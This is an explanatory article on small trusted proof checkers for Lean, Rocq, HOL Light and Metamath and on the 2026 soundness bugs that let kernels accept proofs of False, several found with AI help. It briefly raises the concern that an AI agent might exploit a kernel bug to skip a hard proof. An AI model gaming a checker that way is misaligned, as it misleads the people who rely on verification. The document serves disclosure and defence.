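# Small trusted proof checkers for accepting AI-generated proofs and verified code

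## What is a proof checker, and why can it be small?

A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof of it, both in a formal language, and decides whether every step of the proof follows from fixed rules of logic. The first ones date from the 1960s. Most checkers today are part of a proof assistant, which is larger software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. For decades few people used these tools, because writing a proof in full formal detail took so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

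In 2026 AI systems took over much of that labour. At the start of September Anthropic released a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's AI model Claude produced about 13 million lines in eleven days, and that people wrote one line, the statement of the theorem. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the argument in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,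 came without a traditional paper in English.

Hardly anyone will read all those lines. Yet one day later, the maintainers and users of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of the programs they relied on, a checker named nanoda, has fewer than 5,000 lines of code.

Formalising a proof now takes far less time than it used to. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a 2005 estimate by the researchers Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes one work-week. At that rate, formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 6,640 hours of human work, compared with the 17 hours it actually took. If a research page takes twenty times the effort, which is only a guess, the estimate rises to 132,800 hours.

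### A checker for "if … then"

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check is almost trivial at small scale, and a toy checker shows most of the important ideas.

Take a language with letters P, Q, R for propositions and one connective, the arrow, where A → B means "if A then B". A proof is a numbered list of formulas, each with a reason. For every line the checker also keeps a record of the assumptions on which the line rests. It knows three rules:

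- Assumption: any formula may stand on a line. It rests on itself.
- Modus ponens: from A → B and A, on two earlier lines, B follows. It rests on whatever those two lines rest on.
- Implication introduction: from an earlier line B, and an assumption A, the formula A → B follows. It rests on whatever B rests on, minus A.

The checker will test a proof that implication is transitive: (P → Q) → ((Q → R) → (P → R)). Here is the proof.

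| Line | Formula | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P → Q | assumption | 1 |
| 2 | Q → R | assumption | 2 |
| 3 | P | assumption | 3 |
| 4 | Q | modus ponens, 1 and 3 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | R | modus ponens, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | P → R | introduction, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 |
| 7 | (Q → R) → (P → R) | introduction, 2 and 6 | 1 |
| 8 | (P → Q) → ((Q → R) → (P → R)) | introduction, 1 and 7 | nothing |

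At line 4, the checker splits the formula on line 1 at the arrow. It compares the left half with line 3 and the right half with line 4, symbol by symbol, and both match. It checks line 5 the same way. At line 6, it joins the formulas on lines 3 and 5 with an arrow, compares the result with line 6, and removes line 3 from the list of open assumptions. After line 8, it checks that the final formula is identical to the claim and depends on no open assumptions. Both conditions hold, so the checker accepts the proof.

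A faulty proof of the false claim (P → Q) → (Q → P) might assume P → Q on line 1 and Q on line 2, then derive P on line 3 "by modus ponens, 1 and 2". The checker compares the left half of line 1, which is P, with line 2, which is Q. They differ, so it rejects line 3. It can catch the error without an explanation of why an implication can't be used backwards.

A less obvious failure is to stop the good proof at line 6 and present it as a proof of P → R. Every step is valid, but line 6 still depends on two assumptions, so the proof fails the last test. If the programmer had forgotten that test, "P, assumption" would be a one-line proof of any statement P, and the checker would be worthless even though all three of its rules were correct. This kind of fault is called a soundness bug, and real checkers have had them.

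The whole program fits on a page or two because it only checks proofs and never has to find them. To find a proof of R by working backwards, the author must guess a formula A for which both A and A → R are provable, and there are infinitely many candidates. The checker is given A as part of the proof. For richer logics, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Checking a finished proof is still mechanical, and the computation required depends on the length of the proof and the size of its steps, however hard the proof was to find.

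The same asymmetry appears in machine time for large proofs. OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof used on the order of 10,000 agents at once. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda accepted the complete 61.6-gigabyte proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that a newer checker, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes on 64. Checking can take more work, since a single step in Lean can require a long calculation. A third checker, lean4lean, hit its default step limit on five of the proof's 175,187 files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

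A checker of this kind also applies the same test to a proof whoever wrote it, which was useful well before the AI results of 2026. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled some 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply which others, with contributions from many volunteers and several automatic provers. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics had relied on human moderators to review contributions. Moderators could not have reviewed 22 million statements, so every contribution had to be in Lean.

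### Proof terms, tactics and the kernel

Real proof assistants rarely store proofs as numbered lists. Lean and Rocq store them as expressions in a small programming language, on the idea that a proof of A → B is a function which turns any proof of A into a proof of B. In Lean, the eight lines above shrink to this:

`fun h₁ h₂ p => h₂ (h₁ p)`

The names h₁, h₂ and p stand for proofs of the three assumptions, P → Q, Q → R and P. Applying h₁ to p gives a proof of Q (line 4), and applying h₂ to that proof gives a proof of R (line 5). The `fun` at the front, with its three arguments, corresponds to the three introductions. An expression like this is a proof term, the complete low-level proof stored as data. A proof checker verifies it by type checking, which is also how a compiler makes sure that a function expecting a number does not receive text.

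People usually build large proof terms by writing tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "try induction on n". The proof assistant runs each tactic as a program that builds a piece of the term. Tactics can be enormous and full of faults, and so can the language models that now choose them, but this does little harm because the kernel still has to check the resulting term. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component that must check every proof before it is accepted.

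The kernel of HOL Light is roughly 400 lines of OCaml code. Nanoda, a proof checker for Lean, is more than ten times that size, mostly because Lean's logic has more built into it. One patient person could read all of either program, and both stay the same size however long the proofs they check are.

### Two ways to make a large system trustworthy

Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, begun in 1967, was the first system to combine a formal language for mathematics with a program to check what was written in it. The de Bruijn criterion comes from Automath. Barendregt and Wiedijk define it as "the possibility of independent checking by a small program" (quoted in Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). The proof assistant must output the proof term, so that anyone who doubts the verdict can write and run their own checker. They then need to trust only that checker and the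 logic.

Storing proofs can take a lot of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner was working on a proof assistant called Stanford LCF, on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and proofs kept filling the memory. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to discard the proofs and keep only the theorems. This is safe if only a valid proof can produce a theorem, and Milner used the programming language to guarantee this. He made "theorem" an abstract data type, whose values only a fixed set of functions can create, and those functions were the axioms and inference rules of the logic.

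The toy logic would have three such functions, `assume`, `mp` and `intro`. The good proof becomes a set of nested calls to them that returns a theorem. The faulty proof becomes `mp (assume (P → Q)) (assume Q)`. Here `mp` compares P with Q, the comparison fails, and the function raises an error instead of returning a theorem. Other code can call the three functions in any order and any number of times, but it cannot forge a theorem. HOL Light and Isabelle both follow this design, which is called the LCF architecture.

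Paulson, who created Isabelle, insists that the LCF architecture is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, and that people confuse the two. In its basic form, an LCF system doesn't store a proof that a second program could check. A sceptic has to trust both the kernel that ran and the language around it, since a loophole in the type system would let a program create theorems without proving them. The difference is smaller in practice, because Isabelle and HOL Light can both record proofs for export. Paulson objects to the moral superiority he detects among people who store proof objects, and points out that Rocq users have many tricks for keeping their proof objects small.

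He has a point when colleagues are honest, but the de Bruijn criterion has a clear advantage when nobody trusts the author. A proof script is a program, and in an LCF system it runs in the same process as the kernel that is supposed to constrain it. Compiling a Lean file also runs code that the file's author chose. A proof term in an export file does nothing until a checker reads it. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities stressed that their checks ran on such an export, where malicious code in the sources couldn't interfere. In 2022 Paulson thought it seemed paranoid to prepare for deliberate tampering. By the summer of 2026 people in the Lean community were asking whether an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner calls the worry theoretical and has seen no agent try it unprompted.

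Paulson prefers a further safeguard that neither design provides, a proof that people can read. A mathematician who distrusts all computers can follow the argument in a readable proof, and readers can spot a wrong definition when the steps don't look the way they expect. The large AI proofs of 2026 mostly lack this safeguard. Anthropic says most of its Fermat proof is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. So for now, these proofs depend more on checkers than the proofs Paulson had in mind.

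### Accepting programs from strangers

The same arrangement works for software. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a scheme for running a program from an untrusted author. The author sends machine code along with a formal proof that the code is safe. The recipient's computer checks the proof and, if it passes, runs the code. The check does not depend on who the author is or which compiler produced the code.

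In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) studied how little code the recipient has to trust. They call all the code that a user must assume is correct the trusted computing base, and they measured it in lines, which they admit is crude. Java virtual machines, which also run code from strangers, had trusted computing bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines, and early Java-enabled browsers had averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. Appel and colleagues' own system, for the Sparc processor, had a trusted computing base of fewer than 2,700 lines.

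Most of those lines do no checking. They make up the specification, the formal statement of what the proof must establish. In words, it demands that the program never execute an illegal instruction and never read or write memory outside a permitted range. To make this precise, Appel and colleagues described the processor as a relation s ↦ s′ between one machine state and the next, and gave no next state to any state in which the coming instruction is illegal. Writing ↦* for any number of steps, safety is then

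safe(s) ≡ for every s′ with s ↦* s′ there is an s″ with s′ ↦ s″

so a safe program is one that never gets stuck. The formula is short, but the relation underneath it has to describe what every permitted instruction does. The specification took 1,865 lines, 1,005 of them for the meaning of the instructions alone, which leaves about 800 for the checker. And safety is a modest property. A program can satisfy it and still compute the wrong answer.

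Appel and colleagues also worked out exactly which parts an adversary can safely supply. An adversary can supply the proof and any lemmas and definitions internal to it, because the checker tests each one before using it. The rules and axioms of the logic must come from a trusted source. In their example, an author adds an axiom in the form of a constructor that counts as a proof of any formula, and the checker would then accept everything while still following its rules correctly. The statement being proved and every definition it depends on must also come from a trusted source, because a hostile author could substitute a theorem that is true but irrelevant.

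### What is still left to trust

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a future in which language models write both programs and proofs, and the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Williams makes a stronger claim about the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Both accounts omit a few things that must be trusted. The full list has five items, and the November check addressed each of them.

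- The kernel, or whichever checker gives the verdict. Several separately written checkers accepted the Riemann proof, so a bug would have to be common to all of them.
- The logic and its axioms. Sutherland's log shows that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Separate checkers are no protection against a flaw in the logic they share; here the communities relied on con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.
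- The statement. In Lean the Riemann hypothesis takes one line, but that line mentions the zeta function, whose definition rests on many others in Mathlib. People have to judge whether all of this means what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had vetted it beforehand.
- The toolchain: the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the program that exported the proof, the operating system, and the software that displays formulas on a screen. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same export.
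- The hardware. A memory fault could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, though hardly the same one on many machines.

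## What does a kernel have to check?

The toy checker needs just three rules because its language has only letters and arrows. Mathematicians also need numbers, lists, functions and infinite sets, and a kernel that handles all of these is a much bigger program. The mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, that Lean's official kernel has about 20,000 lines. He added that its developers had not aimed for the smallest possible size.

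The tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, give a good idea of what those lines do. The arena runs 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and many of the tests each target a single job of the kernel.

### The jobs of Lean's kernel

The kernel receives a theorem as a name, a statement and a proof term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, the central step is to work out the term's type and compare it with the statement. In the transitivity proof, for example, h₁ proves P → Q, so the kernel must check that p proves P before it accepts `h₁ p` as a proof of Q. Without that check, it would accept `h₁ p` even if p proved something else. The toy checker could do all of this too.

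The toy checker compares formulas symbol by symbol, so it would treat `1 + 1 = 2` and `2 = 2` as different claims when they should count as the same one. Lean's proof of `1 + 1 = 2` is the single word `rfl`, which proves statements of the form `a = a`. The kernel accepts this proof because it calculates `1 + 1` and gets `2`. Expressions that agree after such calculation are called definitionally equal. A kernel that wrongly treated 1 and 2 as equal would accept a proof about one number as a proof about the other, and a proof of False would soon follow.

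The proof term `rfl` does not record the addition. In *What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation), the logician Andrej Bauer points out that stored proof terms in systems of this kind leave out large amounts of equality reasoning, which the checker has to redo each time. These terms are therefore complete proofs only for a checker that can do the missing calculations.

Lean's equality check has also been too strict. It could accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. On Lean Zulip (2026), Aaron Liu posted an expression that Lean did not accept as equal to 0, although it accepted a slightly longer proof of the same equation. Such gaps make the kernel reject valid proofs, but not accept false ones. The mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel wrote on Lean Zulip (2022) that, as far as he could tell, Mathlib's users had never needed to work around them. On 3 December, theHigherGeometer (2026)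 tentatively reported on Mastodon that the latest test build of Lean closes the gap.

Types have types too. The number 3 has type `Nat`, `Nat` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on. The kernel computes and compares these universe levels. They are needed because the simpler rule `Type : Type`, which gives all types, including `Type` itself, the same type, would allow a proof of False. That proof uses a form of Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, that Jean-Yves Girard found in 1972.

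Propositions are at the bottom of this ladder, in a universe named `Prop`. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. For example, `xs[2]` picks out an element of a list and needs a proof that the list is long enough. If `h` and `h'` are two different proofs of this, `xs[2]'h = xs[2]'h'` still holds. Without the rule, a theorem about one of these expressions would not apply to the other. But the kernel must not apply the rule to data, or 0 and 1 would be equal because both have type `Nat`.

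The kernel must also check that a proof of a proposition such as "there is a natural number" is used only to build other proofs. One proof of this proposition can give 0 as its example and another can give 1. By proof irrelevance, the two proofs are equal. If a function could take a proof and return its example, it would have to return the same number for both, which would make 0 = 1 provable.

A projection takes one component out of a structure, as in `(3, 5).2`, which is 5. The kernel has to check that the structure has the type named in the term and that the component exists. It must also block projections that would extract the number from a proof that some number exists. Several Arena tests concern projections from propositions.

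A kernel also has to check arithmetic. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so ten billion is ten billion nested successors. To check `100000 * 100000 = 10000000000` in reasonable time, the kernel calls an ordinary software library for large integers. If that library got one digit wrong, the kernel would treat two different numbers as equal. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that people can cross-check results with checkers that use different libraries.

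### How one data type could prove False

Most new types in Lean are inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to construct their elements. For example, `Nat` has two constructors, `zero` and `succ`. The kernel generates a recursor from the list of constructors, which combines induction and recursion. Given a result for zero and a way to get from the result for n to the result for n + 1, the recursor for `Nat` produces a result for every number.

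An export file also contains recursors, and the kernel must check that they are correct. If a forged recursor for `Nat` left out the zero case, someone could "prove" False for every number by induction, because the recursor would require only the inductive step, and the step from False to False is trivial.

The declaration itself can also be the problem. Here is one that Lean rejects:

`inductive Bad | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad`

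Each element of `Bad` is a function wrapped in the constructor `mk`. The function turns any element of `Bad` into a proof of False. This sounds circular but perhaps harmless, since `Bad` might be empty. Suppose the kernel accepted this definition and generated a recursor, which lets us extract the function from an element.

1. Take any element b of `Bad`. Unwrapping it gives a function f of type `Bad → False`.
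2. Apply f to b itself. The result, f b, is a proof of False.
3. This recipe works for every b, so it defines a function. Call it `no`; its type is `Bad → False`.
4. The constructor `mk` accepts any function of that type. So `mk no` is an element of `Bad`.
5. Apply `no` to it. The term `no (mk no)` is a proof of False.

Every application in this argument has the right type, so a checker that examined only proof terms would accept it. The fault is in the declaration, which makes `Bad` equivalent to its own negation, like the sentence "This sentence is false." Evaluating the term also never ends, because unwrapping `mk no` gives `no`, which the recipe then applies to `mk no`, recreating the original expression.

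Lean blocks the argument with a rule called strict positivity. A new type may not occur to the left of an arrow in the arguments of its own constructors, as `Bad` does in `Bad → False`. Under this rule, the kernel also rejects some useful types. Aesop, a Lean library that searches for proofs, has such a type in its own code, marked `unsafe` so that it can be used in programs but not in proofs.

Positivity is harder to check when types nest. A tree might have the constructor `node : List Tree → Tree`, where the new type appears inside another type, `List`. As Arthur Adjedj explains on Lean Zulip (2024), the kernel first translates a nested type into several types that refer to each other, then checks sizes and positivity and generates the recursors. Breitner finds the theory behind this plausible but calls the bookkeeping "hairy". The most publicised Lean kernel bug of July 2026 was in that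 bookkeeping code.

### HOL Light, Metamath and Rocq

HOL Light's kernel does almost none of this. It has ten inference rules, including one that gives t = t and another that combines a = b and b = c into a = c. The rest of the logic is three axioms and two rules for introducing new constants and types. HOL Light's types cannot contain numbers or other terms, so the kernel can compare types symbol by symbol, and it needs no universe levels.

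Users of HOL Light still have lists and trees, but they get them by proof. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes the usual construction. The software turns a declaration into an operation on sets, where enlarging the input never removes anything from the output, and takes the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. For `Bad`, the operation amounts to negation, which turns true into false and false into true, so it leaves nothing unchanged. The construction fails because the theorem it needs can't be proved, so the kernel needs no positivity rule to reject `Bad`.

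Metamath's checker has no built-in logic. A proof step names an earlier axiom or theorem and the expressions to substitute for its variables. The checker performs the substitution, compares strings of symbols, and checks that variables required to be distinct remain so. Even modus ponens is an axiom in the library file. A complete checker takes a few hundred lines of Python, but readers have to examine the file more carefully, because a bad axiom there is as dangerous as a bug in the program.

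Rocq's kernel does most of the jobs that Lean's does and at least two more. The first is a termination guard, which it needs because it accepts recursive functions directly. Without the guard, a function defined by `f n := f n` could be given any result type, including False. The guard rejects this function because the inner call is not on a smaller argument. Lean's kernel doesn't need this check because software outside it translates recursive functions into recursors. The second extra job is checking modules, which are bundles of definitions, against their interfaces. If the kernel didn't compare every item, an empty module could pass for one that contains a proof of False.

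| System | Where data types come from | How 1 + 1 = 2 gets its proof | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | Users build them from set theory | Explicit substitution steps | Every step |
| HOL Light | Users build them inside existing types | A series of calls to inference rules | Theorems; proofs on request |
| Lean | Users declare them and the kernel checks them | The kernel calculates | Proof terms without the calculations |
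| Rocq | Users declare them and the kernel checks them | The kernel calculates | Proof terms without the calculations |

### What a larger kernel buys

Built-in calculation makes some proofs possible that would otherwise be hopelessly long. To show that a large number is prime, a Rocq user can write a primality test, prove once that the test is correct, and let the kernel run it. The proof term stays a line or two long, however many steps the run takes. This technique is proof by reflection, and Georges Gonthier relied on it for his 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, which involves a huge number of cases. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, describes Rocq's kernel in such proofs as an unverified rewriting engine, which is fair. HOL Light can run the same calculation, but every small step becomes a call to the inference rules. (Some systems go faster still by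 running compiled code, which adds a compiler to the trusted computing base.)

A kernel also needs definitional equality if types can contain numbers. In Lean, "list of length 3" can be a type, so a program that expects three numbers can't receive four. The kernel then has to calculate to recognise that a list of length 1 + 2 is a list of length 3.

The logic also becomes stronger, which means assuming more. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) determined how much more for statements about natural numbers and sets of them. Lean proves such a statement exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves it with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that ZFC alone can't prove they exist. HOL Light's logic is weaker than plain ZFC. Most set theorists would not worry about the extra assumption,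 and few theorems need it.

### Paulson's objection

Paulson published his essay on 30 July 2026, five days after a bug let Lean's kernel accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he thinks the design of Lean and Rocq makes them more likely. He cites Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil. Inductive types, recursive functions and pattern matching can instead be built from a few basic axioms, as they are in Isabelle and HOL Light. This is laborious, he says, but a mistake in the work can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the construction like any other proof.

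In the 1980s Paulson painstakingly built a large class of recursive functions from the existing rules of Martin-Löf type theory, a relative of the logics of Lean and Rocq. The field eventually accepted a new rule for recursion instead, and years later a paper mistakenly credited Paulson with adding such a rule.

He blames stored proofs for the habit, because only systems that keep proof objects seem to him to need everything in the kernel. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either, since nanoda also accepted the false Collatz proof. He knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed.

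Two days later, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), which addresses Paulson's point without replying to him directly. According to de Moura, the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. An AI system from OpenAI then found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. That comes close to the case Paulson had never seen. De Moura also defends proof terms because they keep the kernel separate from the software that writes the proofs.

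Programmers who discussed the essay on Hacker News gave a different reason for large kernels. They said many Lean and Rocq users want to run the programs they prove things about, and want proofs as files they can keep and share. One commenter wrote that HOL Light "only cares about delivering theorems". Another replied that hardly anyone extracts programs from proofs in practice, and that Isabelle can export programs without storing proofs. On the memory burden, a commenter named nrds had responded to an earlier post by Paulson with the objection that Lean doesn't unfold the proofs of finished theorems either.

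Paulson is right that a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs, but storing proofs isn't what makes a kernel large. Metamath stores every step and has the smallest checker of the four. Lean's and Rocq's kernels are large mostly because they do calculations and their types depend on the results.

That work is also more feasible for Lean than he suspected. In August, Breitner released a tool that rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves the rules its recursor should obey. But these rules are then theorems that a proof has to cite, rather than calculations the kernel does automatically. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic itself to make checkers easier to write.

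Paulson recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to those who value soundness above all else, and says that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two but far fewer than "certain other systems". Bug counts are weak evidence of how sound a system is, because they depend on how many people look for bugs as well as how many exist. In 2026 Lean got most of the attention, from volunteers and from AI systems built to find vulnerabilities. A bug can survive for years in a system with a simple logic and few users because nobody has tried to exploit it. Paulson acknowledges that someone might find a monstrous bug in Isabelle tomorrow.

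## Have proof checkers accepted false theorems?

Yes, and people found such cases far more often in 2026 than before. Before that, people found about one soundness bug a year in Rocq. Paulson traces several of these to pattern matching in recursive functions. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in its arithmetic in 2022.

People usually demonstrate a bug of this kind with a short proof of False, because every statement follows from False in all these logics. A checker that accepts one such proof will therefore also accept proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, of its negation and of 0 = 1.

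### A three-day search with Claude

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for soundness bugs in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean. After about 72 hours Claude had found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

The counts of seven for Rocq and none for Lean aren't comparable. Rocq's kernel has more to attack because it includes a termination guard and a module checker, which Lean's kernel lacks. Tips also direct a search towards places experts already suspect, so the count depends on the tips as well as the kernel.

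Claude also missed at least one way to prove False in Lean's official kernel, where it found none. One of the bugs people found that summer affected every version of Lean before 4.32.2, according to VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, so the bug was present while Claude was searching the kernel.

Claude found bugs in both nanoda and lean4lean, which people run to double-check the official kernel. A bug in nanoda alone can't get a false theorem past someone who also runs the official kernel, but it makes the second check less reliable. In July, a false proof took advantage of this weakness.

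### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly applying one rule to a positive whole number. If the number is even, it is halved. If it is odd, it is tripled and one is added. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, the keyword that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and the trick behind it needed no extra axioms. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. According to the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he published the disproof "cheekily" as part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle.

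The proof relied on a missing check in the kernel's code for nested types. Suppose `Labelled A n` is a type of lists whose elements have type A. The number n is a phantom parameter, meaning that it appears in the type's name but not in any of its constructors. Now suppose a tree has a constructor that takes a `Labelled Tree n`. The kernel replaces this with an auxiliary type, which omits n because the constructors don't use it. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the omitted argument, so an author could use a malformed expression for n. De Moura explains that this was enough to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

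Nanoda did check that argument, but it had an unrelated bug. When a term took a component out of a structure, nanoda didn't verify that the structure had the type named in the term. The old nanoda therefore wrongly accepted the expression in Kumar's proof that the official kernel skipped. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

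Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was released a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of False and opened an issue. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day.

Strangely, a proof that needed two unrelated bugs appeared within days of the fix for one of them. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find this bug had only recently become available.

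Kumar's proof triggered the bug through metaprogramming, which is code in a Lean file that runs during compilation and can send declarations directly to the kernel. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered it. If someone writes the same declaration as normal source code, Lean reports an error, because the untrusted software that translates source code into terms checks the argument that the trusted kernel did not check.

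Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify memory. The kernel has to reject a bad declaration wherever it comes from.

The bug received an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws on 20 August, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) reproduces that entry. VulnCheck rated the bug medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, and noted that an attacker must get a metaprogram to run inside the Lean process, for example through a malicious library. This description understated the risk for people checking proofs from strangers. The metaprogram only has to create the bad declaration once, because the declaration survives export and a fresh kernel reading the export file would accept it too. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026), the bug worked even against comparator,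 the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

### Eight soundness bugs in thirty days

Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs, including the one Kumar used. Only some of these bugs could make comparator accept a false proof, because comparator passes the exported proof to a kernel in a separate process, and the false proof must still work after export.

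Three of the eight did not affect comparator:

- Version 4.32.1, from 22 July, fixed a missing check on opaque definitions, whose values other proofs can't look into. The kernel has to make sure that a value contains no free variables, meaning variables that nothing in the term introduces. It did this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque ones. The mistake resembles the toy checker forgetting to test for open assumptions. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.
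- Version 4.33.0, from 10 August, made the kernel reject names that clash with the ones it invents for the auxiliary types described above.
- The same version fixed a soundness bug in Lean's module system, which controls what one file can see of another.

Exploiting any of the three bugs required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bugs gave an attacker little new.

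Two other bugs did affect comparator, according to Lean's release notes for 4.33.0 (2026). One was the Collatz bug, and the other concerned universe levels. A definition's universe level can be an expression with variables, and for some values of those variables it may work out to `Prop`. The kernel has to detect this possibility because stricter rules apply to propositions than to data, but it failed to do so for some expressions.

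Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find the bugs in universe levels, auxiliary names and the module system. Nanoda caught all of them, so people who ran it alongside the official kernel were safe from these bugs.

The remaining three were harder to find. Selsam reported these too, this time using OpenAI's internal models. Lean's developers first shipped the fixes in version 4.33.1 on 21 August, and the fixes appear in the release notes for version 4.34.0 of 14 September.

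**The equality cache.** Lean's equality check can accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. This gap became dangerous because the kernel also recorded the equalities it had established and grouped equal terms together. After accepting a = b and b = c, it would find a and c in the same group and accept a = c as well, so the result of a check depended on which checks had come before. When the kernel generated a recursor, it could get different results at different stages, and the recursor's type would then disagree with its computation rule. This was enough to prove False, even though every recorded equality was correct. The kernel now stores each result separately and no longer combines them.

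The kernel also used to install generated recursors without checking them. Lean's release notes for 4.33.1 (2026) describe a new check that each recursor has a valid type and that its computation rules preserve types. This check is a second safeguard because it would catch the bad recursor whatever caused the disagreement.

**The test for propositions.** To enforce the rule against extracting data from proofs, the kernel must check whether a type is a proposition. It did this by computing the type's universe and comparing the result with `Prop`. In some malformed terms, the computation got stuck before it reached a universe. The kernel should have rejected these terms, but it treated the type as a non-proposition and skipped the rule, so an author could extract data from a proof. The first fix missed a copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel, which the developers removed in another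 change.

Nanoda also accepted this false proof. That makes this case worse than the Collatz case, where the author needed an outdated version of nanoda with an unrelated bug.

Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a compiled Lean program runs, counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It stored the count as a 32-bit number and didn't check for overflow. With enough references, the count wrapped around, and the runtime could then free an object that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a proof of False. The kernel's logic was correct, and reading its source code would not have revealed the problem. The runtime now freezes a counter that overflows.

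Version 4.33.1 also addressed a risk in GMP, the library that does Lean's arithmetic on large numbers. Lean's official Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2, and versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer and by default does not calculate with numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes.

Some false proofs in Lean don't involve the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "checked" proof that exploits a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings. The security research company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and says it was not a kernel soundness bug.

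### Honest proofs and crafted ones

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, rejects two extreme reactions that people might have. One is that the papers with Lean code are definitely correct. The other is that the Lean code proves little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems cheat. The summer's bugs support the post's position.

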